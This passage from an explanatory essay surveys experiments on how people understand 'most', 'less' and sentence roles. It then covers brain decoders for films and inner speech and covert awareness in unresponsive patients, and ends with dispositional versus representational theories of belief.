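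Davies asked whether a much smaller difference could matter. The clause about combining words can be built into the clauses for the predicates, which leaves 20 clauses instead of 21. Under the new clause for "F", any sentence joining it to a name is true if the person named is bald. A speaker with the separate combining clause could lose the ability to understand every sentence through one fault and still know what each word stands for, while a speaker without it would need ten faults to lose them all. It is hard to imagine a lesson that would distinguish the two speakers.

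Evans's speakers, however, agree on what every sentence means. Williams points out that philosophers who use these theories to describe how a speaker's mind works don't have to say how an interpreter should choose the meanings of whole sentences. Evidence of learning and loss could show that a speaker builds "John is bald" out of parts, but it would not answer Quine's more general claim that rival translations of her sentences could fit all the facts.

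### Most of the dots

Linguists face a similar choice with real words. Suppose a picture contains 10 blue dots and 8 yellow ones. Each row of the table gives a different definition of "Most of the dots are blue."

| Definition | In this picture |
|---|---|
| The blue dots outnumber the other dots | 10 > 8 |
| The blue dots outnumber what is left when their number is subtracted from the total | 10 > 18 − 10 |
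| The blue dots are more than half of the total | 10 > 18 ÷ 2 |
| After each other dot is paired with a blue one, some blue dots are left over | Two blue dots are left over |

The definitions agree about every finite collection of dots, so asking people which pictures the sentence fits can't distinguish them. In *The Meaning of ‘Most’*, Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues (2009) tried to distinguish them by looking at people's mistakes. They tested the pairing definition, which had seemed attractive because a person can pair things off without being able to count.

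Twelve adults each saw 360 displays of yellow and blue dots and judged whether most of the dots were yellow. Each display lasted 200 milliseconds, which is too short for counting. Some displays scattered the dots at random. Others put each dot from the smaller group beside a dot of the other colour, so that the leftover dots stood alone. If people understand "most" by pairing dots of different colours, they should have done better on the paired displays than on the scattered ones, but they did not. They were much more accurate when each colour had its own column, apparently because they could compare the lengths of the columns.

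With the other layouts, accuracy fell as the two numbers got closer, in a pattern typical of the approximate number system. This is a capacity for rough, rapid estimates of quantity that humans share with rats and pigeons. In the standard model, an estimate of *n* dots varies around *n* with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. The number *w*, called the Weber fraction, measures how noisy a person's estimates are. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two groups is then

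Φ((n₂ − n₁) ÷ (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where n₂ is the larger number and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Doubling both numbers makes no difference, so 12 dots against 16 is as hard as 6 against 8.

The use of this system matters because it estimates the size of groups without representing individual dots, so it can't pair them. To check that pairing was possible in the time available, Pietroski and colleagues also showed another 24 people displays with ready-made pairs and asked for the colour of the leftover dots. Their Weber fraction was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for people judging "most" in such displays. For 12 dots against 16, these figures correspond to about 97 and 73 per cent correct. People judging "most" evidently didn't look for leftover dots, even though they could have done better that way.

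### Subtraction, and a comparison with "more"

That left the question of which numbers people compare. Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of most*, tested this using a limit on vision. From a brief flash, people can estimate the total number of dots and the number in about two of the colours, but no more. People who estimated the number of non-blue dots by adding up the other colours should therefore do worse as the number of colours increases, while people who subtracted the blue dots from the total would need only two estimates, however many colours there were.

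Twelve adults answered the question "Are most of the dots blue?" for 400 displays with two to five colours, each shown for 150 milliseconds. The number of colours made no detectable difference to accuracy. The Weber fraction was about 0.3 throughout, although adults comparing two groups directly usually achieve about 0.14 or lower, which is more precise. So people seem to have used the noisier method of subtraction even when there were only blue and yellow dots.

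Lidz and colleagues explain this with their Interface Transparency Thesis, according to which people checking whether a sentence is true are biased towards the procedure that directly carries out the operations in its meaning. They may use another method if they have reason to, but the bias can show up even when another method would be more accurate. FORRT's *Interface transparency and the psychosemantics of most*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, using Bulgarian and Polish words for a majority, and records it as successful.

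An accuracy of 0.3 in one laboratory and 0.14 in another might reflect different participants or displays. Knowlton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) made a better comparison in *Linguistic meanings as cognitive instructions* by changing one word. If there are only two colours, "more of the dots are blue" and "most of the dots are blue" are true of exactly the same displays. The researchers proposed that "more" compares the two colours, while "most" compares one colour with the whole collection.

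Their six experiments used several kinds of evidence. When 200 adults were asked to place dots on a tablet to make a sentence true, they tended to put the colours in separate clusters for "more" and to mix them for "most". Children aged four to eight did the same. In another experiment, 236 children answered a question containing either "more" or "most", such as whether the blue team had painted most of the dots, and then tried to touch where the middle of each colour had been. They were less accurate about the colour the question hadn't mentioned when the word was "most". This would be expected if they had compared the blue dots with the whole collection and paid less attention to the other colour.

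In the final experiment, 68 adults saw the same 100 brief displays. Those judging "more" were more accurate than those judging "most". In a display with 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones, "more" requires comparing 22 with 9. "Most" requires comparing 22 with 31 − 22, which is also 9 but combines the errors from estimating two larger numbers.

The effect was in the predicted direction but smaller than expected. A formula in Hunter and Wellwood's *Linguistic meanings interpreted* (2023) implies that subtraction should have made these judgments between about 1.3 and 1.9 times as noisy, depending on the display. The fitted Weber fractions were 0.20 for "more" and 0.24 for "most", a ratio of 1.2. The ratio could be this low if some people judging "most" compared the colours directly at least some of the time. Knowlton and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between groups don't establish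 that every English speaker understands "most" in the same way.

### Does the procedure belong to the meaning?

An obvious objection is that these experiments show how people check a sentence, not what it means. Someone can look in an encyclopaedia to find out whether most birds can fly, but that doesn't make encyclopaedias part of the meaning of "most". Pietroski and colleagues accept that there are endlessly many ways to check any sentence. They claim only that, in well-controlled conditions, people default to the procedure that the meaning supplies.

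Register, Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, tested whether there is any such default. They suspected that hundreds of brief trials had pushed people towards quick estimates, so they gave about 300 people a single display each, with no time limit, and asked how they had reached their answer. With 19 scattered dots, nearly half said they had counted. With 39 dots, more people estimated, and when those dots were arranged in pairs, about a fifth used the pairs. In a second experiment, people who judged 20 displays counted less than those who judged one or four, and ten participants said they had switched from counting to estimating.

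In a further experiment, people answered questions about "most" just as accurately when given percentages or many other kinds of information as when given exact numbers. Register and colleagues conclude that people probably don't compute "most" in any single way, and that how they process it may reveal more about context and inference than about the word's logical form.

Their results are a serious problem for inferring a word's meaning directly from a procedure. They are less of a problem for the claim that there is a bias, since most people given paired dots still relied on number. They also don't explain the difference between "more" and "most". The two groups in Knowlton's final experiment saw the same displays for 200 milliseconds and had the same number of trials, so task demands alone can't explain why one group did worse, and something about the word must have contributed.

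Hunter and Wellwood offer an account of how a meaning could favour some procedures without being one. They suggest that understanding "Most of the dots are yellow" produces a sentence in the language of thought with this structure:

|DOT & YELLOW| > |DOT| − |DOT & YELLOW|

The upright bars stand for "the number of". Different mental systems can interpret this sentence. The approximate number system supplies rough estimates for its parts, and a slower system supplies exact counts. Neither system has instructions for pairing, because the sentence doesn't require it.

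They admit that this partly just records the results, since they stipulate that no system can use pairs to interpret the sentence and don't derive this from anything else. Their account also seems to predict that someone who has carefully counted 51 yellow dots and 49 blue ones will subtract 51 from 100 before answering, which is implausible. They don't explain in detail why people follow the structure of the sentence in some situations and ignore it in others.

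Even if they are right about the inner sentence, its structure may not be part of what the English sentence says about the world. Pietroski and colleagues imagine Alex, who learned "most" as a comparison of numbers, and Bob, who can't count and has always understood it in terms of pairing. The two men talk without difficulty and never disagree about whether a sentence with "most" is true. As with Ruth and Simon, who processed "if" differently, whether Alex and Bob give the word the same content depends on whether content includes how a person represents the conditions under which a sentence is true. The dot experiments can't settle that, because people who disagree about what content includes can accept the same results.

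The experiments also give little support to the idea that such a difference could fail to show up in behaviour. Their evidence consists entirely of people's answers, errors, memories and the pictures they made. Alex and Bob would agree in ordinary conversation, but they would probably make different mistakes when dots flashed up for a fifth of a second. Davidson's interpreter would miss this because she has no instruments for timing a display, but a psychologist could detect it with a computer screen, without scanning anyone's brain.

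### Is everyone judging the same thing?

The argument from the dot experiments depends on the rival definitions being true in the same situations. Some linguists doubt that all of these definitions capture what people mean by "most". Kotek, Sudo and their co-authors argued in 2015 that "Most of the dots are blue" can also mean that the blue dots are the largest group. With 10 blue dots, 8 red and 7 yellow, the sentence would be true on that reading but false if "most" means more than half. *On how verification tasks are related to verification procedures*, a reply by Hunter, Lidz and colleagues, describes this as a claim that the sentence has two distinct truth conditions. If it does, the ambiguity shows in which pictures people accept, and how they check either reading is a separate question.

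Another possibility is that "most" requires more than a bare majority. Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, cite evidence that people sometimes take it to mean significantly more than half. Pietroski and colleagues had looked for this in their dot experiment but did not find it. When the colours were in separate columns, with 10 yellow dots and 9 blue ones, participants judged that most of the dots were yellow in 94 per cent of trials.

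The difference may depend on the task. Sarafoglou, Giacobello and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, estimated each person's threshold for a word, the percentage above which that person begins to accept it. They reanalysed data from 63 people tested twice and found overwhelming evidence that thresholds had changed, although each person's thresholds stayed in the same order. In a new experiment, 178 people judged the same words in written descriptions and in pictures of dots. The two tasks differed in how much thresholds varied from person to person and in how vague the thresholds were.

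These results make it risky to generalise from experiments with flashing dots to the word "most" in ordinary talk. If one speaker accepts "most" at 52 per cent and another only at 60 or above, they differ in when they take the sentence to be true, and an investigator can find that difference by listing the percentages each accepts. The investigator can use errors and response times to look for a further difference in how people represent the word only after matching them on those judgments.

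### A hidden "not"

Some words may contain a negation that speakers never pronounce. Linguists have suggested that "few" is built from "not" and "many", and that "less" contains a similar negative element. English spelling doesn't show this, but these words seem to take more effort to process. People make more mistakes with "few" than with "many", and with "fewer than half" than with "more than half". According to Sarafoglou and colleagues, earlier research found that this extra difficulty stayed the same however close the percentage in a picture was to the threshold.

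In an experiment published in 2015, the neurolinguist Yosef Grodzinsky and several colleagues tested whether "less" is harder to process than "more" because of the words or because of the comparison itself. People heard sentences with "more than half" or "less than half" and then judged pictures as quickly as they could. They were slower and less accurate with "less". When the researchers replaced the sentences with the symbols > and <, the difference disappeared, even though the pictures and the comparisons were the same. So the difficulty does not come from judging that one quantity is smaller than another.

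This supports a hidden negation but does not establish it, because "less than half" might be a less common phrase, or people might expect descriptions to mention what there is a lot of. In 2020 Grodzinsky and another group of colleagues combined response times with brain imaging and found a single cluster of activity linked to the negative expressions. It was in the left anterior insula, which lies beneath the frontal lobe, and was separate from the traditional language areas and the areas active when people compared quantities.

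A response delay of a tenth of a second looks the same whether it comes from negation or from an unfamiliar phrase, but imaging can show activity in a separate place, which suggests a separate operation. However, the researchers found that place by looking for any activity the negative expressions added, so its location doesn't show that the operation is negation. It would help to know whether the same area responds in the same way to an ordinary spoken "not". Even if it does, a speaker whose "less" didn't contain negation could still apply the word to all the same pictures. The hidden "not" would then be like the arrow in Ruth's brain, which served the same function as Simon's "not" and "or".

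### Who did what to whom

"The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck" contain the same words but differ in content, because one can be true when the other is false. Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) imaged people's brains as they read such sentences and found patterns of activity in a region of the left temporal lobe that distinguished the two events. The patterns could not simply have reflected which noun came first, because the sentences included passive versions such as "The ball was hit by the truck".

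In a second experiment, Frankland and Greene found that patterns in one area carried information about who was acting, while patterns in a neighbouring area carried information about who was acted on. They compared these areas to the registers of a computer, which hold different values at different times. The area for the actor could hold "dog" while someone reads that the dog chased the man, and "man" when the roles are reversed.

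This kind of neural evidence would help with Evans's speakers. We would not expect a brain that stored each sentence separately to use the same pattern for the dog whenever the dog was the actor. If the same pattern recurs across many sentences, the brain probably builds their meanings from parts. The evidence is still correlational, though, and finding information in one area does not prove that the rest of the brain uses it.

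The experiment also relied on knowing in advance what the sentences meant. Frankland and Greene could label a pattern "dog as actor" because they had chosen the sentence and could assume that their volunteers understood English. They could also have found out who had chased whom by asking any of the volunteers.

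## What can brain recordings reveal about what a person is thinking?

Frankland and Greene knew which sentence each volunteer was reading and looked for patterns of brain activity that went with it. A decoder works in the opposite direction, using brain activity to infer what the person saw, heard or thought. Recent decoders can describe a remembered film clip or transcribe sentences that someone says silently. Simpler methods suggest that some patients who seem unconscious can understand and follow an instruction.

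### How to build a decoder

*Can we read minds by imaging brains?* (Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, 2022) describes a very simple decoder modelled on a 2001 experiment. People look at pictures of faces and houses in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The scanner records one number for each of many small blocks of tissue, called voxels. With 1,000 voxels, each picture yields 1,000 numbers, which define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. Researchers label the points "face" or "house", and a program finds the boundary that best separates the two groups. When someone looks at a new picture, the program checks which side of the boundary its point falls on.

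This decoder can only output "face" or "house". To describe something that isn't on a list, a decoder has to represent meanings as numbers. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used a language model to do this, in five steps.

1. Six volunteers watched video clips in an fMRI scanner, and other people wrote twenty captions for each clip.
2. A language model turned each caption into a list of numbers, called semantic features. Captions with similar meanings get similar lists.
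3. Horikawa fitted a model that predicts these features from brain activity.
4. The volunteers watched new clips and later recalled them, and the fitted model predicted features from their brain activity.
5. A second language model started from a meaningless placeholder and changed the words over a hundred rounds, keeping the versions whose features best matched the predicted ones.

The fitting in the third step is fairly simple. Let x be the list of voxel measurements for a clip and y the features of its caption. The program looks for a table of weights, W, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

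Σ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part measures how far the prediction Wx is from the correct features for each training clip and adds up the results. The second part penalises large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit random noise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a new recording x′, the predicted features are Wx′.

### Films, stories and imagined words

Horikawa's method belongs to a line of work that drew wide attention in 2023, when Jerry Tang and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct language that people were hearing or imagining. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) explains that they mapped brain activity to representations of meaning, which then guided a system that generated text. Researchers have since transferred decoders trained on stories to new people by matching their brain responses to silent films with those of the original participants, according to *Rapid cortical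 mapping with cross-participant encoding models*.

Horikawa measured accuracy by checking whether each generated description was closer to the captions of the right clip than to those of 99 others. This was true about half the time when volunteers were watching the clips, compared with 1 per cent by chance. When they were remembering the clips, accuracy reached nearly 40 per cent for the best volunteers. The descriptions also captured some of the relations between things, since shuffling their words made them match the clips less well.

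The decoder did not need the volunteers to describe the clips to themselves in English. They were native speakers of Japanese, and the method worked almost as well when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas. But the decoder had learned from captions of ordinary videos, so it is unclear whether it could tell a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man. The descriptions also rarely mentioned emotions, because the caption writers were told to focus on what was visible. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and denies that it literally reconstructs mental content.

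Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, is much faster than fMRI but has not yet produced free transcription. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a current test that uses more than a hundred hours of recordings made during speech listening. The decoder is given each word's start time and ranks fifty candidates for the word. Wrong guesses are often close in meaning to the correct word. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the top guesses for "night" also included "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed".

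Imagined words are harder to decode than heard ones. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) reports better-than-chance results for people whose data was not used in training, but a decoder can beat chance and still make many errors. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) combined brain data with a language model's predictions of the next word. The best combination gave the language model more weight for imagined speech than for heard speech. So when the brain signal is weak, more of a plausible transcript comes from patterns in what people usually say.

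### Words spoken silently

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with paralysis who had implants in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The researchers gave three of them sentences to say silently, and a decoder transcribed the words in real time. The error rate was between 14 and 33 per cent with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26 and 54 per cent with 125,000 words, which two participants tried.

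Decoders do far better when people try to speak aloud. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with severe paralysis who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of them right.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for silent speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow from a brain area that represents speech, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. Decoding failed when the task was to remember a single arrow or copy a shape made of three lines. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

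The researchers later had the woman with the joystick do the arrow task sometimes using words and sometimes using a mental picture. She remembered every sequence with both methods, but the signal in the speech area was stronger when she used words. Someone who saw only the joystick could not have told which method she was using. But she could have said, so the recording revealed nothing that could not also be learned from her behavioural dispositions.

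When participants were free to think about a favourite film quotation or food, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with a few plausible phrases. Kunz and colleagues did not publish these phrases because they could not tell whether they represented what the participants were thinking. They would not have been able to tell even if the transcript had been fluent.

### Patients who follow commands without moving

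Some patients cannot say or show what they are thinking. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a brain injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, the tennis instruction activated the supplementary motor area, while the walking instruction activated a different set of areas, including the parahippocampal gyrus. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that her responses were similar to those of healthy volunteers. She seemed to have understood and followed the instructions.

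Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for more such patients at six centres. They used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 responded on at least one of these tests. The tasks required minutes of sustained effort, so a brief, automatic reaction to a word like "tennis" is unlikely to explain the responses.

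A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 43 of them responded on fMRI or EEG. Agreement between the two methods was barely above chance, at 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or the methods may measure different things.

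Later studies have tried cheaper, more portable equipment. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a study that used light to measure blood oxygen in the brain and found signs of awareness in 7 of 50 patients who showed none in their behaviour. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), du Bois, Korik and colleagues used EEG to assess patients and select some for training with a brain–computer interface.

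Some positive results may be false alarms. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven rarely gave a positive result. The other three, including the rebuilt version of du Bois and colleagues' analysis, gave one for 14 to 23 per cent of patients. Repeated testing raised the false-positive rate, in one analysis from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent when patients had seven chances to pass.

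These figures do not show that the patients in earlier studies were unaware. Gorenshtein and colleagues had to guess at details missing from the publications, and they tested the du Bois analysis without a further check that would have reduced its false alarms to about 2 per cent. They also found a correction for one of the other two analyses that reduced false alarms in new patients from 23 per cent to under 1 per cent. The corrected analysis still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. So the method can work, but a positive result is hard to interpret unless the researchers have tested their exact procedure on people who received no command.

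Owen's patient is strong evidence for the weak thesis, because nobody at her bedside could have found out that she was imagining tennis. But her case doesn't support the strong thesis, which requires two people with the same dispositions but different thoughts. Her dispositions presumably differed from those of a patient who understood nothing, because if doctors could have repaired the connection between her brain and her muscles, she would have squeezed a hand when asked, and the other patient would not.

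Better observation of behaviour may reveal understanding that now takes a scanner to detect. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes one such method. If a camera can pick up a tiny voluntary movement that a doctor misses, the patient's behaviour did show understanding, but too faintly for the naked eye.

### When does decoding count as mind reading?

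The tennis scan showed that the woman could follow an instruction, but not what she thought about her situation. To find out, doctors would need a way to ask her questions. Rathkopf and colleagues describe a proposal in which patients who can't move at all would count backwards to say yes and imagine a placid lake to say no. They regard this as communication rather than mind reading, because the patient is using a code agreed on with the doctor, just as she might have used her voice.

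On their account, researchers read a mind when they meet four conditions:

1. They find out the content of a mental state.
2. They do so by predicting something about the experimental condition, such as whether a picture showed a face.
3. The prediction does not exploit words or other conventional symbols that the person intentionally produces during the test.
4. The algorithm that makes the prediction receives only brain data.

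The last two conditions apply only to the test. While training the decoder, researchers may ask people what they see and use the answers. Horikawa's descriptions of remembered clips seem to qualify, because the volunteers recalled scenes and did not have to put them into words. The sentences that Kunz's participants said silently on request probably don't qualify, because saying them was a way of communicating. Their counting is a borderline case, because they were using number words but not to tell anyone anything.

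By this standard, even the decoder for faces and houses reads minds, so scientists have been reading minds for more than twenty years. Rathkopf and colleagues accept this surprising result. They argue that no sharp line separates "brain reading" from mind reading, and that decoders are better or worse in four respects.

| Respect | A decoder is more impressive if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | It distinguishes more possible contents | It picks one photograph out of 1,000, not 500 |
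| Generalisability | The test differs more from the training | It works on sighted people after training on blind people |
| Independence from the stimulus | The thought owes less to what researchers present | It names the painter someone is daydreaming about |
| Independence from background knowledge | It relies less on what researchers already know | It gives the colour of a car in a film without a list of the film's cars |

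Improving decoding in one respect often makes it worse in another. For example, a language model can make a transcript more detailed, but only by adding background knowledge. Thoughts can also always be more detailed than an experiment can distinguish. A decoder may detect that someone is looking at a chair, when she is thinking that it is a Barcelona chair, designed by Mies van der Rohe in 1929.

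Researchers decoding a daydream have no picture or sentence to compare with the decoder's answer, the same problem Kunz and colleagues had with free thought. Rathkopf and colleagues have no general solution, but they describe a partial one from a 2016 study by Jesse Rissman and colleagues, in which people wore cameras around their necks for three weeks. Weeks later, the researchers showed each person photographs from that person's camera and from other people's. They could tell from brain activity, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether a photograph came from the person's own life. Because they knew whose camera had taken each photograph, they could check the answers.

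Even if people think in inner sentences, as the language of thought hypothesis holds, and a scanner could read them all, researchers would still have to translate them into English. Rathkopf and colleagues think that several translations might be equally defensible, much as Quine argued that "gavagai" could be translated in more than one way. Researchers could not let the person choose a translation during the test, because that would be asking for a report.

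### Information that the brain may not use

A decoder can also succeed by using differences in brain activity that the brain itself does not use. For this reason, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information.

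Their best example concerns moving images. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. If the dictum were a good guide, motion should be easier to decode from V5/MT+. But in a 2009 fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues, the decoder was right 86 per cent of the time using V1 and 65 per cent using V5/MT+. Decoders can also miss what an area represents. In macaques, fMRI decoding failed to identify individual faces from an area where single-neuron recordings show that the brain represents them strongly.

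This doesn't matter for some purposes. Someone who only wants to know whether a volunteer is watching an action film or a romantic comedy can use any signal that works, even if it only reflects how much movement is on the screen. But it matters a great deal for finding out what someone believes. Byrne's walker noticed a rabbit in the grass. A companion might have looked in the same direction and had the same image on her retina without noticing the rabbit. A decoder that used early visual areas might decode "rabbit" from both.

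To show that the brain uses the information found in a recording, researchers need evidence that this information guides what a person thinks and does. In 2007, Mark Williams and colleagues looked for such evidence by recording brain activity while people judged shapes. Two brain regions carried information about the shapes, but only one carried clearer information when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues think even this kind of link is not enough, because unused information may be correlated with the information the brain does use. They recommend testing a psychological model of how people use the information. For instance, if people sort pictures by where the brain's response falls relative to a boundary, they should answer faster when it falls further away, and experiments have found that they do. This strengthens the case that the brain uses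 the information, but the added evidence comes from behaviour.

### Passing thoughts and standing beliefs

Decoders learn by matching brain activity to events at particular times, such as a word or a film clip. This suits them to occurrent thoughts, but a standing belief like Nora's about the milk mostly produces no activity to match. Researchers could prompt her with a picture of the fridge, as Rissman and colleagues did with photographs from people's lives. If they then decoded "milk", they would have found a thought the picture brought to mind. To conclude that she had held the belief all along, they would have to assume that the picture revived it and did not just make her guess.

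Researchers would also have to work out what attitude Nora was taking. She might believe there is milk in the fridge, hope there is, or be picturing milk because somebody had mentioned it. Horikawa's decoder worked on remembered clips because watching and remembering share many semantic features, so the description alone does not show whether someone is seeing a scene or recalling it. Researchers could train another decoder to distinguish believing from hoping, but they would need examples of each, and the obvious way to get them is to ask people what they believe and hope.

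### Could a decoder overrule the person it learned from?

Every decoder described here depends at some point on what people do or report, or on an assumption about what people normally think in a given situation. Horikawa assumed that volunteers saw roughly what the caption writers described. When he trained the decoder on captions with scrambled words, it produced scrambled descriptions. It might seem that we could never be justified in trusting a decoder trained this way over the person in the scanner.

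An instrument can be more reliable in a particular case than the evidence people used to calibrate it, especially if we can explain why that evidence is wrong. People once had little but their own sense of hot and cold to check a thermometer against, yet we now trust a thermometer over a feverish man who says he is freezing.

When a decoder and a person disagree about what the person thinks, which one to believe depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose Nora answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what she thinks. Her sincere answers are right 99 per cent of the time, the decoder is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 108 times, and Nora will be right in 99 of those cases, so we should usually believe her. Now suppose she has a reason to lie and only half her answers are true. She and the decoder will disagree about 500 times, and the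 decoder will be right in 450 of those cases, so we should usually believe it instead.

The calculation assumes that the decoder remains 90 per cent accurate when Nora lies, although it was trained on her honest answers. Lying might change the brain activity it relies on. Researchers could check by having her lie about things they can verify in some other way, as Rissman could with the cameras. If the decoder remained accurate, they could justifiably trust it over her word. They would not be trusting it over everything she was disposed to do, however, because a liar would act on what she really thought in other situations.

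Nora and Vera are the harder case. They behave alike, but tiredness reverses Vera's ranking of the drinks, while it spoils only Nora's reach for the tea and leaves her ranking unchanged. If researchers train a decoder on each woman's choices between many pairs of drinks on mornings when she is rested, and then use it when she is tired, its output will indicate that Nora wants tea and Vera wants coffee.

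A decoder calibrated on behaviour could therefore detect a difference that no behaviour would reveal. But to conclude that Vera wants coffee, the researchers must assume that the decoded pattern still indicates what she wants when she is tired. They could instead conclude that, when she is tired, the pattern is only part of the mechanism that moves her hand. More data from rested mornings would not settle the question. Nor would asking Vera on tired mornings, because she would say, just as Nora does, that she had meant to make tea.

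## If brain and behaviour disagreed, which would decide what a person believes?

Whether Vera wants coffee when she is tired depends partly on what it is to want something. Belief raises the same question, and philosophers' two main theories answer it differently.

### A pattern or a record

On the dispositional theory, believing something is having a certain pattern of dispositions. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023) includes dispositions to act, feel and reason. Each belief has a typical pattern, and *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) allows either common sense or science to specify it. Nora believes there is milk in the fridge if she fits the pattern closely enough. A brain scan might help predict what she would do or feel, but it would only be evidence about the pattern. Once the whole pattern was known, no further fact about her brain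 could show that she believed something else.

On the representational theory, believing something is having an inner representation of it that is stored and used in a certain way. Fodor developed the metaphor of a "belief box" for this. If the inner sentence THERE IS MILK IN THE FRIDGE is in Nora's belief box, she believes there is milk in the fridge, and if it is in her desire box, she wants there to be. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a theory of this kind in *Against dispositionalism* (2017). They dislike the metaphor because it suggests that all beliefs are in one place, but they hold that people literally store beliefs, as computers store data.

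Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a stored representation is a belief because it obeys the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs. Scientists have to discover these laws. They cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, who had people do a boring task and then asked them to tell others that it was fun. People paid $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think $1 was too little to justify a lie, so people who thought of themselves as good unconsciously came to believe that they had told the truth.

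If this theory is right, evidence from the brain could in principle override evidence from behaviour. For example, investigators might find that a person had acquired and stored a representation the way people normally acquire and store beliefs, but that something prevented it from affecting what the person said or did.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Suppose Martin sincerely says that people of all races are equal and argues for it well. But he crosses the street to avoid men of another race and is surprised when a colleague of that race makes a clever remark. Does he believe what he says?

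Schwitzgebel thinks Martin only partly believes in equality, because he fits some of the pattern for that belief but not the rest. Schwitzgebel describes similar cases, such as a mother who says her son doesn't smoke marijuana but is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. Once we have described everything such people are disposed to do, think and feel, Schwitzgebel sees no further question about what they really believe.

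Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that someone like Martin believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. On their view, he stores the two beliefs in separate fragments of memory. He uses one when he speaks and plans, and the other guides quick reactions such as crossing the street. Less troubling beliefs can also be stored separately. David Lewis once noticed that he believed Nassau Street and a railway were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. He had never put these beliefs together.

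Other philosophers hold that people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. Marley-Payne rejects this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. He traces its appeal to the idea that beliefs are intelligent states and that only conscious or linguistic processes are sophisticated enough to involve them.

A brain finding could matter a great deal to a representationalist here. If investigators found that Martin stores a representation that the races are unequal and uses it to draw conclusions, he would hold contradictory beliefs. If they found no such representation, only a link between certain faces and fear, he would believe in equality and have a bad habit.

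The two findings would usually go with different behaviour, because a belief should combine with other beliefs to produce new conclusions, and a link between faces and fear could not do that. But if two men somehow had all the same dispositions, including private ones, and differed only in what they stored, a representationalist could say they had different beliefs, while Schwitzgebel would have to say they believed the same things to the same degree.

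### How many beliefs about one carton?

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is organised. One of his objections is the problem of causal specification. Suppose Nora goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it. She also believes that there is milk in the fridge door, that there is at least half a carton, and that the milk is where she usually keeps it. If each belief is a separate representation, there should be a fact about exactly which of them caused her to go. It is hard to believe that there is always such a fact, or that we explain her trip wrongly if we describe her belief slightly differently.

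He raises a similar problem about tacit beliefs. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than 127. Storing a separate representation for each number would be absurd. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that people believe only what they store, and can infer the rest. They predict that, other things being equal, people will take longer to confirm that there are fewer than 127 planets than to confirm that there are eight, because inference takes time. Speed alone is not a reliable test, since recalling an old password can take longer than making an easy new inference.

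This reply implies that people often say "she believes" when, strictly speaking, they should say "she would at once conclude". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory conflicts with many ordinary judgements about belief, but they think the science of belief should correct those judgements, much as doctors revised their judgements about polio.

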